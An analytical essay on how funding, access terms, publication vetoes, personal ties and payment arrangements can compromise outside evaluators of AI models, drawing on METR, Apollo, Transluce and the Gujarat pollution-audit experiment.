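In 2026 OpenAI reportedly bought Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to test their own AI applications for security flaws, whichever developer's model they use. Customers run the tests and see the results, and the core code is public, so OpenAI would find it hard to falsify a score. It could more easily influence which attacks the software runs by default. If a new attack worked mainly against OpenAI's models, the company could be slow to add it, and most users would not know it was missing.

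No AI developer owns Artificial Analysis, which publishes widely used comparisons of models' quality, speed and price. It sells subscriptions and private testing, including to AI companies. A developer could stop buying these, but it would have trouble keeping its model out of the rankings, because Artificial Analysis can buy access to a released model like any other customer. This puts it in a stronger position than a tester that needs early access, as long as no single customer supplies too much of its income.

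### What a developer could take away

| Tester | Main sources of money | What a developer could withdraw | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, some government money | Free tokens, early access | None published |
| Apollo Research | Developers' fees, investors, some donors | Contracts, early access, orders for Watcher | None published |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, some developers' fees | Contracts, early access | OpenAI delayed disclosure; no significant effect on scores |
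| LMArena | Investors, fees from developers and other firms | Fees, unreleased models | Private tests and hidden scores for a few developers |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private testing | Fees | None published |
| Scale AI | Sales of training data; Meta owns 49% | Orders; Meta could also sell its stake | None published |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, if the purchase is complete | Staff, budget, the product itself | None published |

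"None published" is weak reassurance, because most of these testers don't release figures that could reveal an effect. Epoch and LMArena, the only two with something in the last column, are also the two whose data outsiders could examine. Epoch splits its scores by what OpenAI can see, and LMArena had released enough votes for Singh and colleagues to reconstruct how often it showed each model. To allow similar checks, Apollo could publish how often its findings are unfavourable for each paying customer, and Scale could let an outside group rerun a sample of its rankings of Meta's models.

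## Control over access and publication

Even an evaluator like METR, which takes no money from AI companies, can test an unreleased model only on the developer's terms. The developer decides how long the test may last, what the contract allows and whether to invite the same tester back. It doesn't have to explain these decisions, so an evaluator could lose access to the next model because of a harsh report, even if no one had threatened it.

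A developer can also weaken a test by allowing too little time for it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of large-scale risks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had half that time with Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. Short deadlines probably favour the developer overall, since a hurried tester is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist.

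### The terms of METR's pilot

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then chose which of its non-public information METR could disclose in its public report.

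The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This improved on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit some reports for approval. After the approval review of its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR removed details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato, who listed these cuts, wrote that none of them affected the conclusions or tone.

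In the pilot, the companies could still withdraw silently, and they could redact or anonymise their own information. METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some "interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims were removed without a note. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment that nothing else important is missing, and they can't tell how much the companies removed.

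METR acknowledges that its reliance on good relationships with the companies influenced both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

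METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships. Since a careful evaluator would leave out claims about any company that it couldn't defend, this suggests that METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. That would be bias, though probably mild, because the claims were peripheral. A reader who commented on the report thought the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This seems right, since a company can release a model without METR's help.

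The lack of comparisons between companies may matter more to readers. A business choosing a supplier, or a legislator deciding which developer needs the most supervision, would want to know which company did worst, and that company gains the most from the omission. METR had a decent reason for caution, though, because the companies shared different information and a ranking could have put the one that revealed the most at a disadvantage.

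METR stands by its conclusions, and no published evidence contradicts them. METR itself disclosed most of what outsiders know about its compromises, and an evaluator that discloses nothing may have made worse compromises.

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review that took them into account. METR published both versions and explained the differences, so readers could see the original criticism.

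The companies agreed to give up their right to approve METR's publication for the pilot only. In June, OpenAI again had the right to approve a METR publication, the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Confidentiality also restricts what METR's staff can say outside its reports. Under the policy METR (2026) described in February, they may comment on developers only on the basis of public information, and should avoid sweeping statements about which company is ahead. They refer to an unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda". They also don't confirm that they lack access to a model, because that would help others work out which models they can access. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they limit what the outsiders who know most about unreleased models can say about them in public.

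### How silent exits distort results

In an invented example, ten companies agree to a test and four get bad results. Three of those four withdraw before publication, and nobody tells the public. The published report covers the remaining seven companies, one of which has a bad result. Every sentence in the report could be accurate, but readers would see a rate of bad results of 1 in 7 (14 percent) when the true rate is 4 in 10 (40 percent).

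| What readers know | What they can conclude about the rate of bad results |
|---|---|
| The seven published results | It appears to be 14% |
| The seven results, and that three companies withdrew | It is between 10% and 40% |
| All ten results | It is 40% |

If the tester announces the withdrawals, readers can work out that between one and four of the ten companies did badly. If the tester also names the three companies, customers and journalists can ask them for an explanation. But readers still wouldn't know what the tester found, which matters a great deal if people are already using the product.

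Announcing withdrawals could solve most of the problem if readers assumed the worst about every company that withdrew. A company with a mediocre result would then do better to publish it, and only those with the worst results would have a reason to withdraw. Real audiences seem to be less suspicious than that. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) studied films that distributors had withheld from critics before release. These films tended to be worse than average, yet they earned more than similar films that critics had seen in advance. Many filmgoers apparently didn't infer from the missing reviews that a film was likely to be bad.

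The best argument for silent exits is that fewer companies would join without them. Suppose public exits deter two of the four companies with bad results in the example from joining, and all the others finish. Readers then see two bad results among eight companies, or 25 percent, which is still closer to the truth than 14 percent. If all four stayed away, readers would see no bad results. Whether silent exits help therefore depends on how many companies they attract, and METR's pilot can't show that. METR named the four companies that finished, but outsiders can't know whether a fifth started.

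A tester could name the participating companies before the work starts. A company could still withdraw, but people would notice that its results never appeared.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its next round of outside testing in advance. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, says that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. In September, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist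 yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, agrees that its access differs from an employee's. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce takes no payment and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because nobody outside OpenAI can test those models later.

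Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to NPR, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee may therefore be able to point Apollo to a problem, but Apollo would still need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence to publish it.

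OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's announcement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this and welcomes the four assessors as credible partners, but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise. It also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to an outside check.

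| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the tester can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Anything that depends on non-public information, including conclusions about risk | That OpenAI had this right |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Its own non-public information, or all of its results if it withdraws | Which redactions METR thought important, but not who withdrew |
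| Apollo with OpenAI | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and refusals to confirm limited its conclusions |
| Transluce with OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's right to tell readers about restrictions gives OpenAI a reason to use them sparingly, since disclosing an important redaction could embarrass the company. Readers still won't see the redacted evidence. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but the public may never learn whether it did.

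### Early access for journalists

Journalists who review products face a milder form of the same dependence. A company often lends them a product or gives them an account before release, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. This agreement, called an embargo, lets reviewers test the product properly without racing one another. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, for example, had two weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and said so at the start of his review.

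The company chooses which reviewers get early access. A reviewer who has to wait for the public release may publish days after everyone else, when many readers have lost interest. The threat of losing early access can therefore influence what a review says, even if the embargo only restricts when it is published.

Some companies have used this power openly. In December 2020 the chipmaker Nvidia told the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed that it would stop sending its graphics cards for review because the channel paid too little attention to ray tracing, a way of rendering light that Nvidia was promoting. Other reviewers protested, and Nvidia backed down within days. They could protest because Hardware Unboxed was able to publish Nvidia's message, which an AI evaluator under a strict confidentiality agreement might not be able to do.

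Companies can also control which version reviewers see. Before the video game *Cyberpunk 2077* came out in December 2020, its maker gave reviewers only the PC version. Early reviews were mostly enthusiastic, but the game ran so badly on older consoles that Sony removed it from its online shop a week after release. The reviewers may have judged the PC version fairly, but console players bought a different one. Similarly, voters on LM Arena judged a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta didn't release.

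Companies can set conditions on how their products are tested. When Nvidia launched its RTX 5060 card in May 2025, it gave some outlets the necessary software early in return for publishing previews that used games and settings Nvidia had chosen. Other reviewers had to wait until the card was on sale. An AI company could do the same by giving early access to journalists who agree to try its suggested prompts.

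Such conditions usually do only temporary damage when anyone can buy the product. Other reviewers can test the card, game or chatbot after its release and correct a misleading first impression, though many people will have bought it by then. They cannot do this for a model that the developer never releases.

### Account bans and safe harbours

Academics can test public chatbots without an invitation, but they need accounts. The terms of service often forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may have to try. The developer can suspend the account in the middle of a study, and a researcher who has broken the terms may also worry about a lawsuit.

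The artist Reid Southen showed in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of film stills, and Midjourney banned him. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook said their method broke its privacy rules. Companies have to protect users' privacy, so it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a ban is meant to protect users or the company.

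Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for people who test AI systems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

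The technical protection is harder to provide, because a request for dangerous instructions looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted outsiders, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, so that the company doesn't choose its own critics. Another option is to give researchers who lose their accounts an independent appeal.

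Companies have only partly adopted these ideas. By 2024 several developers had promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way to steal users' data, but the promises often didn't cover research on bias or harmful advice. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

The European code of practice contains a stronger promise. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators they have given access under the code, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. But the code covers large-scale risks and evaluators the company has accepted, so it offers little protection to a student who studies a chatbot's racial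 bias from an ordinary account.

Safe harbours also protect only people who already have access. They would have helped Southen, but they wouldn't require a developer to show METR an unreleased model or renew a university's free credits.

### Confidentiality without a veto

Developers have good reasons to want some control over publication. A report could reveal training methods that a rival could copy, or describe a way around safeguards before the company has fixed the flaw. Evaluators can also misunderstand an unfamiliar system. METR (2026) accepts much of this argument, saying that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and that it is very reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks. Without these protections, developers would probably share less, and the tests would be worse.

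None of these reasons requires a veto over conclusions.

| Developer's concern | Terms that address it | Terms that go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The developer can redact specific technical details, and the tester can say what kind of evidence is missing | The developer approves the whole report |
| Security flaws | The tester delays the dangerous details for a fixed period | The developer decides when the tester may publish |
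| Factual mistakes | The developer sees a draft and can publish a reply | The developer can rewrite the conclusions |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's safety claims are wrong, because publishing it gives attackers little help and customers may need to know at once. A fixed deadline would keep a slow repair from delaying publication indefinitely.

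Trade secrets are more difficult, because the secret may be the main evidence. If a tester concludes that a developer's monitoring is weak but can't say why, readers have to trust the tester. The tester could still publish its conclusion, how confident it is and how much of the evidence the developer removed. It could also let someone both sides trust compare the full and redacted versions.

The wording of the contract matters even when the two sides have a good relationship. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions went well beyond the confidentiality check that METR informally expected. If OpenAI intends to use that right only to protect secrets, it would lose nothing by writing that limit into the contract.

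Letting a company withdraw silently makes joining less risky, but it doesn't protect secrets or security, or correct mistakes. It may have been a reasonable concession for a first attempt. The case for it weakens once companies have been through the process and know what to expect.

Even a contract that protects a tester's conclusions doesn't guarantee that the company will invite the tester back. Transluce's pilot starts in early December 2026 and lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore have to finish a report on OpenAI while negotiating with the company for better access.

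## Personal ties and the limits of disclosure

Even a good contract between OpenAI and Transluce can't rule out conflicts of interest among individual assessors. An assessor might own OpenAI shares, live with an OpenAI employee or hope to join the company next year. An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still employ people with ties like these.

### Shares and hoped-for jobs

Whether a tie could sway someone's judgment depends partly on its size. Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 in an index fund, which holds shares in all the large listed companies. If 4 percent of the fund is in Amazon, and Anthropic accounts for 5 percent of Amazon's value, she indirectly owns $400 of Anthropic. A harsh report that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost her $40. A former employee with $2 million in Anthropic shares would lose $200,000 from the same report.

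Hardly anyone would soften a report to save $40, so the fund doesn't create a meaningful conflict of interest over Anthropic. It does give her some financial interest in AI as a whole. If a third of the fund depends on AI, a 10% fall across the industry would cost her about $6,700, but very few reports could cause a fall that large.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that a lead auditor should own no direct shares in the company under audit and should disclose indirect ones, while other team members should disclose any shares they hold. Kalkar and colleagues favour a stricter rule, under which nobody evaluates a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. Neither rule covers shares in a rival. Someone with a large holding in OpenAI could gain from a damaging report on Anthropic, and readers might mistake the report's harshness for independence.

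A job that an evaluator hopes to get can matter more than shares. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a co-founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister, the other founder, and starts an evaluation organization. Their father, who has invested in the company, funds the organization through his charity. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman uses the story to criticise AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations set by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. He argues that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

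The family is exaggerated, but the job offer is realistic. If an evaluator earns $250,000 and could earn $1 million at a developer, a report that lowers her chance of an offer by 5 percentage points costs her an expected $37,500 a year. That is over 900 times her loss on the index fund, and a disclosure form that covers only investments wouldn't reveal it.

Research on finance suggests that the effect of a hoped-for job depends on who is hiring. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, the analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies did. In contrast, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator. Overall, the prospect of private work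 seemed to make these lawyers more aggressive, probably because law firms wanted people who had shown skill in hard cases.

An AI developer may also want to hire the person who found the worst flaw in its model. But an evaluator who hopes to join the company she is testing is more like the analysts than the lawyers, because the lawyers' future employers were mostly not the companies they had pursued.

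### A reporter's partner

In 2025 Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter *Platformer*, opened his columns about AI with a note that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, because a reporter in this position may still care about the partner's career, and the household may gain if the company's shares rise.

Disclosure still helps. Readers can compare the coverage with that of reporters who have no such tie, and critics have a reason to look for slips. It also protects the reporter from accusations of hiding something, which the *Washington Post*'s opinion section invited when it left out Bezos's interests. But a disclosure can appear only in a published story, so it does almost nothing about bias by omission, as when a reporter chooses not to pursue an unflattering story.

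Recusal would address the problem of omission if a colleague took over the subject. A large newspaper can arrange that for stories about one company, but it is much harder for a small newsletter, and for any reporter who covers AI full time, because news about OpenAI or Google often affects Anthropic too.

### One social circle

Some critics think the problem extends beyond particular couples and job offers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but argues that it would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the rules for accountants, who can't normally audit people they have dated or lived with.

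Regulators enforce rules on auditors' personal ties to clients. In 2016 the accounting firm EY paid $9.3 million to settle American regulators' charges over two auditors' relationships. One had become a close friend of a client's finance chief, and the other was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accountant. Whether METR has a comparable problem depends on which employees have the ties and whether they assess the companies involved. Readers can't learn either of these things from a general statement about "some staff".

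The same people also move between evaluators, funders and developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley runs Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum. He used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and he directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have supported METR. The proposals for reform also come partly from people with such ties. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors on the auditing paper include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI.

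Friendship could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a friend. A subtler danger is that people with the same training and friends overlook the same things. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. Both will miss it 4 percent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 percent of the time if they always make the same mistakes, because the second evaluator will never catch a flaw the first one missed.

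Evaluators reply that they need people who know how developers work. Barnes, who founded METR and once worked at OpenAI, argues that companies' safety claims increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore has to hire people who might otherwise work at those companies. Financial regulators also recruit from banks. Defenders add that critics should point to bad decisions instead of inferring them from personal ties.

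The reply is convincing about hiring but less so about shared offices, which METR could presumably give up without losing expertise. Requiring examples of bad decisions is fair before accusing someone of bias, but it is too strict a standard for preventing bias, because outsiders can rarely tell when a test was not run. METR's record includes some evidence against capture, such as its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report.

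METR promises in its conflict policy summary to mitigate conflicts where possible and to use the relevant assessment to disclose any that remain. It could make those disclosures more informative without naming anyone, for example by reporting how many assessors had worked at the company or had a close friend or partner there. The published part of Apollo Research's policy requires recusal for financial interests but doesn't mention friends, partners or former employers.

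### Beliefs about AI

Believing that AI is a grave danger doesn't in itself give a tester a stake in her results, but she can acquire a stake in being right. If she has publicly predicted a catastrophe, or her donors give money because they fear one, a reassuring result could damage her reputation or reduce her income. An alarming result could do the same to someone who has built a career on mocking such fears.

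It is hard to predict which way a belief will bias a particular judgment. A worried tester might exaggerate a model's dangerous abilities, yet be lenient with a developer she considers more careful than its rivals. Critics of the evaluators also have strong opinions. Bak-Coleman calls warnings that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank claims". Kalkar and colleagues worry about ideological capture and want more testing of AI in everyday use. Two of them organise a programme that does such testing.

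Kalkar and colleagues concede that ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Recusal would be a poor remedy because it would exclude almost everyone who has thought about the subject. They propose that evaluators make their value judgments explicit and keep a record connecting each finding to the evidence. Evaluators also shouldn't decide which risks call for regulation. A tester could then report that a model helps with a step in making a weapon and leave lawmakers to decide how much that matters.

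Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping simulated cases into AI evaluators' routine work to check their competence, much like the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories sometimes take. An oversight body could use the same method to look for favouritism by giving two groups of evaluators identical evidence under different developers' names. Simulated cases with a known answer could also show whether pessimistic evaluators see danger where there is none. These tests would work better for graded transcripts and written safety arguments than for live models, which experienced testers can often recognise.

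### What happens when advisers disclose

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate how much money was in each of six jars of coins. These estimators saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from other students who had examined them closely. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses.

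The researchers varied how the advisers were paid. In one group, advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more if the guess was high, and the estimators learned this in only one of those two groups. The average results were roughly as follows.

| Advisers' pay | Advisers' suggestion | Estimators' guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.50 | $14.20 |
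| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by about $4. The estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase, and their guesses rose by $1.30. Advisers earned the most when their conflict was disclosed, while estimators did worse than they did without disclosure.

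Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they hear. They may also feel that a warning gives them permission to put their own interests first. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a later paper by the same researchers, reports a series of experiments that support both explanations.

The student advisers were advising strangers and had no reputation to protect, whereas METR publishes its reasoning under its own name and expects to be judged on it for years. The listeners' weak correction for bias probably carries over to AI evaluation better than the advisers' behavior does. A reader who learns that an assessor owns shares in the developer still doesn't know whether to discount the report slightly or ignore it, and can't examine the product to find out.

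Later work is more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn down the payment that created it, and so gave less biased advice. Voluntary disclosure had the same effect, apparently because advisers wanted to be able to report that they had no conflict. When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure made their advice more biased, as in the coin experiment.

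The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers were expected to put the client first. AI evaluation is too young to have such a strong shared norm, though its practitioners are trying to write one.

Together, the experiments suggest that disclosure works mainly by prompting people to drop their conflicts, rather than by helping readers correct for them. An evaluator can turn down a consulting fee or sell listed shares to avoid declaring them, but she can't undo a former job and wouldn't end a marriage for that reason.

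### When disclosure isn't enough

Disclosure can be enough when the stake is small or when readers can repeat the work. A columnist with a few shares in Google can compare public chatbots if he discloses the shares and publishes his prompts. An evaluator needs to remove large conflicts before a confidential test of an unreleased model.

| Tie | Can the evaluator end it? | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
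| Index fund | Yes, but it would achieve little | General disclosure |
| Direct shares in the developer or a rival | If someone can buy them | Sale, or recusal until then |
| Partner employed by the developer | No | Recusal from testing that developer |
| Recent job at the developer | No, but it matters less with time | Cooling-off period |
| Talks about a future job there | Yes | Recusal as soon as talks begin |
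| Ordinary friendships | No | Disclosure and a mixed team |
| Beliefs about AI | No | Open methods and varied testers |

Selling shares isn't always possible. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees can't easily sell theirs at short notice because many leading developers are still private companies. Giving the shares to a sister, as in Bak-Coleman's story, leaves them in the family. Promising them to charity is better, but the owner will probably still want the charity to receive as much as possible.

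Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for people who leave a developer to test it and for testers who leave to join one. Cooling-off periods for departing testers are hard to enforce in California, where METR and several developers are based, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. American accounting law avoids this problem by restricting the audit firm instead of the employee. If a member of the audit team becomes a client's finance chief, the firm can't audit that client for a year. A similar rule could require an AI evaluator that lost a lead assessor to OpenAI to stop assessing OpenAI for a while.

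How long former employees should wait before auditing a developer is debatable. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's releases, so a one-year gap would span some six models. By then, much of a former employee's inside knowledge would be out of date and some of their loyalty would have faded. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where a long gap would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. They acknowledge that a conflicted subcontractor might then do the real work while the lead auditor leads in name only, and they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

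The shortage of experts is a better argument against blanket bans than against recusal. Suppose 60 people are qualified to lead an audit, and half of them own shares in one of five developers, with six people holding shares in each. Barring all shareholders from auditing would leave 30 people. Barring them only from auditing the company whose shares they own would leave 54 for each developer. If they also had to recuse themselves from auditing that company's rivals, the number would fall to 30 again, so it may be more sensible to apply that rule only to large holdings while experts are scarce.

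Developers can also look for evaluators with fewer personal ties to their staff, but these evaluators may have commercial ties. Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Accenture's consultants are less likely to share an office or a worldview with Anthropic's safety staff. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic set up a business group to help clients adopt Claude, so Accenture could lose sales if its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe.

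## What other industries show about who picks and pays the tester

Anthropic chose Accenture and METR as evaluators, and it can choose others next year. Most industries with outside auditors use a similar arrangement, known as "auditee pays", in which the company under test picks and pays the tester. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the outcome, a client can reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

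As with company-funded research, clients' choices can distort the overall results even if no auditor ever changes a finding. Suppose a strict firm and a lenient firm each audit 50 factories that break pollution limits, for the same flat fee. The strict firm reports every violation and the lenient one reports none. If a fifth of the strict firm's clients move to the lenient firm each year and nobody moves back, the strict firm has about 26 clients left after three years. The share of violations reported to the regulator falls from about half to about a quarter, though neither firm has lowered its standards. In practice, the strict firm would also notice that it was losing clients to the lenient one, which would give it a reason to report fewer violations.

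### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose High Court introduced outside pollution audits in 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, took measurements and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. Under rules that looked strict, an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports.

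But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly selected about half for four changes:

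- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

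The other plants went on hiring their own auditors.

#### What happened to the reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of plants in both groups. Auditors in the old system didn't know that anyone might check their readings. The table gives the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit.

| | According to auditors | According to repeat measurements | Difference |
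|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditors | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants with assigned auditors | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For dust from boilers, auditors placed 73 percent of plants there, while the colleges found only 19 percent. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. Some of the clustering persisted under the new system, where auditors placed 39 percent of plants just below the limit and the colleges 14 percent.

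In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest firms. Whether a particular AI evaluator is honest may likewise depend on the contract it is working under.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system. J-PAL, the research network that several of the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the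 old system account for part of the average difference. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were real.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts and most remained above the limit. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's power, in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. Plants apparently cleaned up when an honest report would have been likely to bring a severe penalty.

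Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

#### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would achieve alone. There were too few plants to test each separately.

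The accuracy bonus started a year later than the rest of the new system, so there is some evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, but any other change that affected only these plants at the same time could have produced the same jump. The evidence on repeat measurements is weaker. Auditors in the old system seem to have reported more accurately after the colleges made a surprise visit to one of their clients.

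Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants paid into a central pool but still chose their auditors, they could keep shopping for lenient ones. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe even a well-paid, randomly assigned auditor with little risk of being caught. So the experiment supports separating auditors from the companies they audit, but only together with checks on the auditors' work.

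Gujarat adopted only some of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. J-PAL describes this as adopting the tested reforms statewide. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, had paid for the experiment. Nobody seems to have tested whether the reform works without the repeat measurements. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme but changed nothing.

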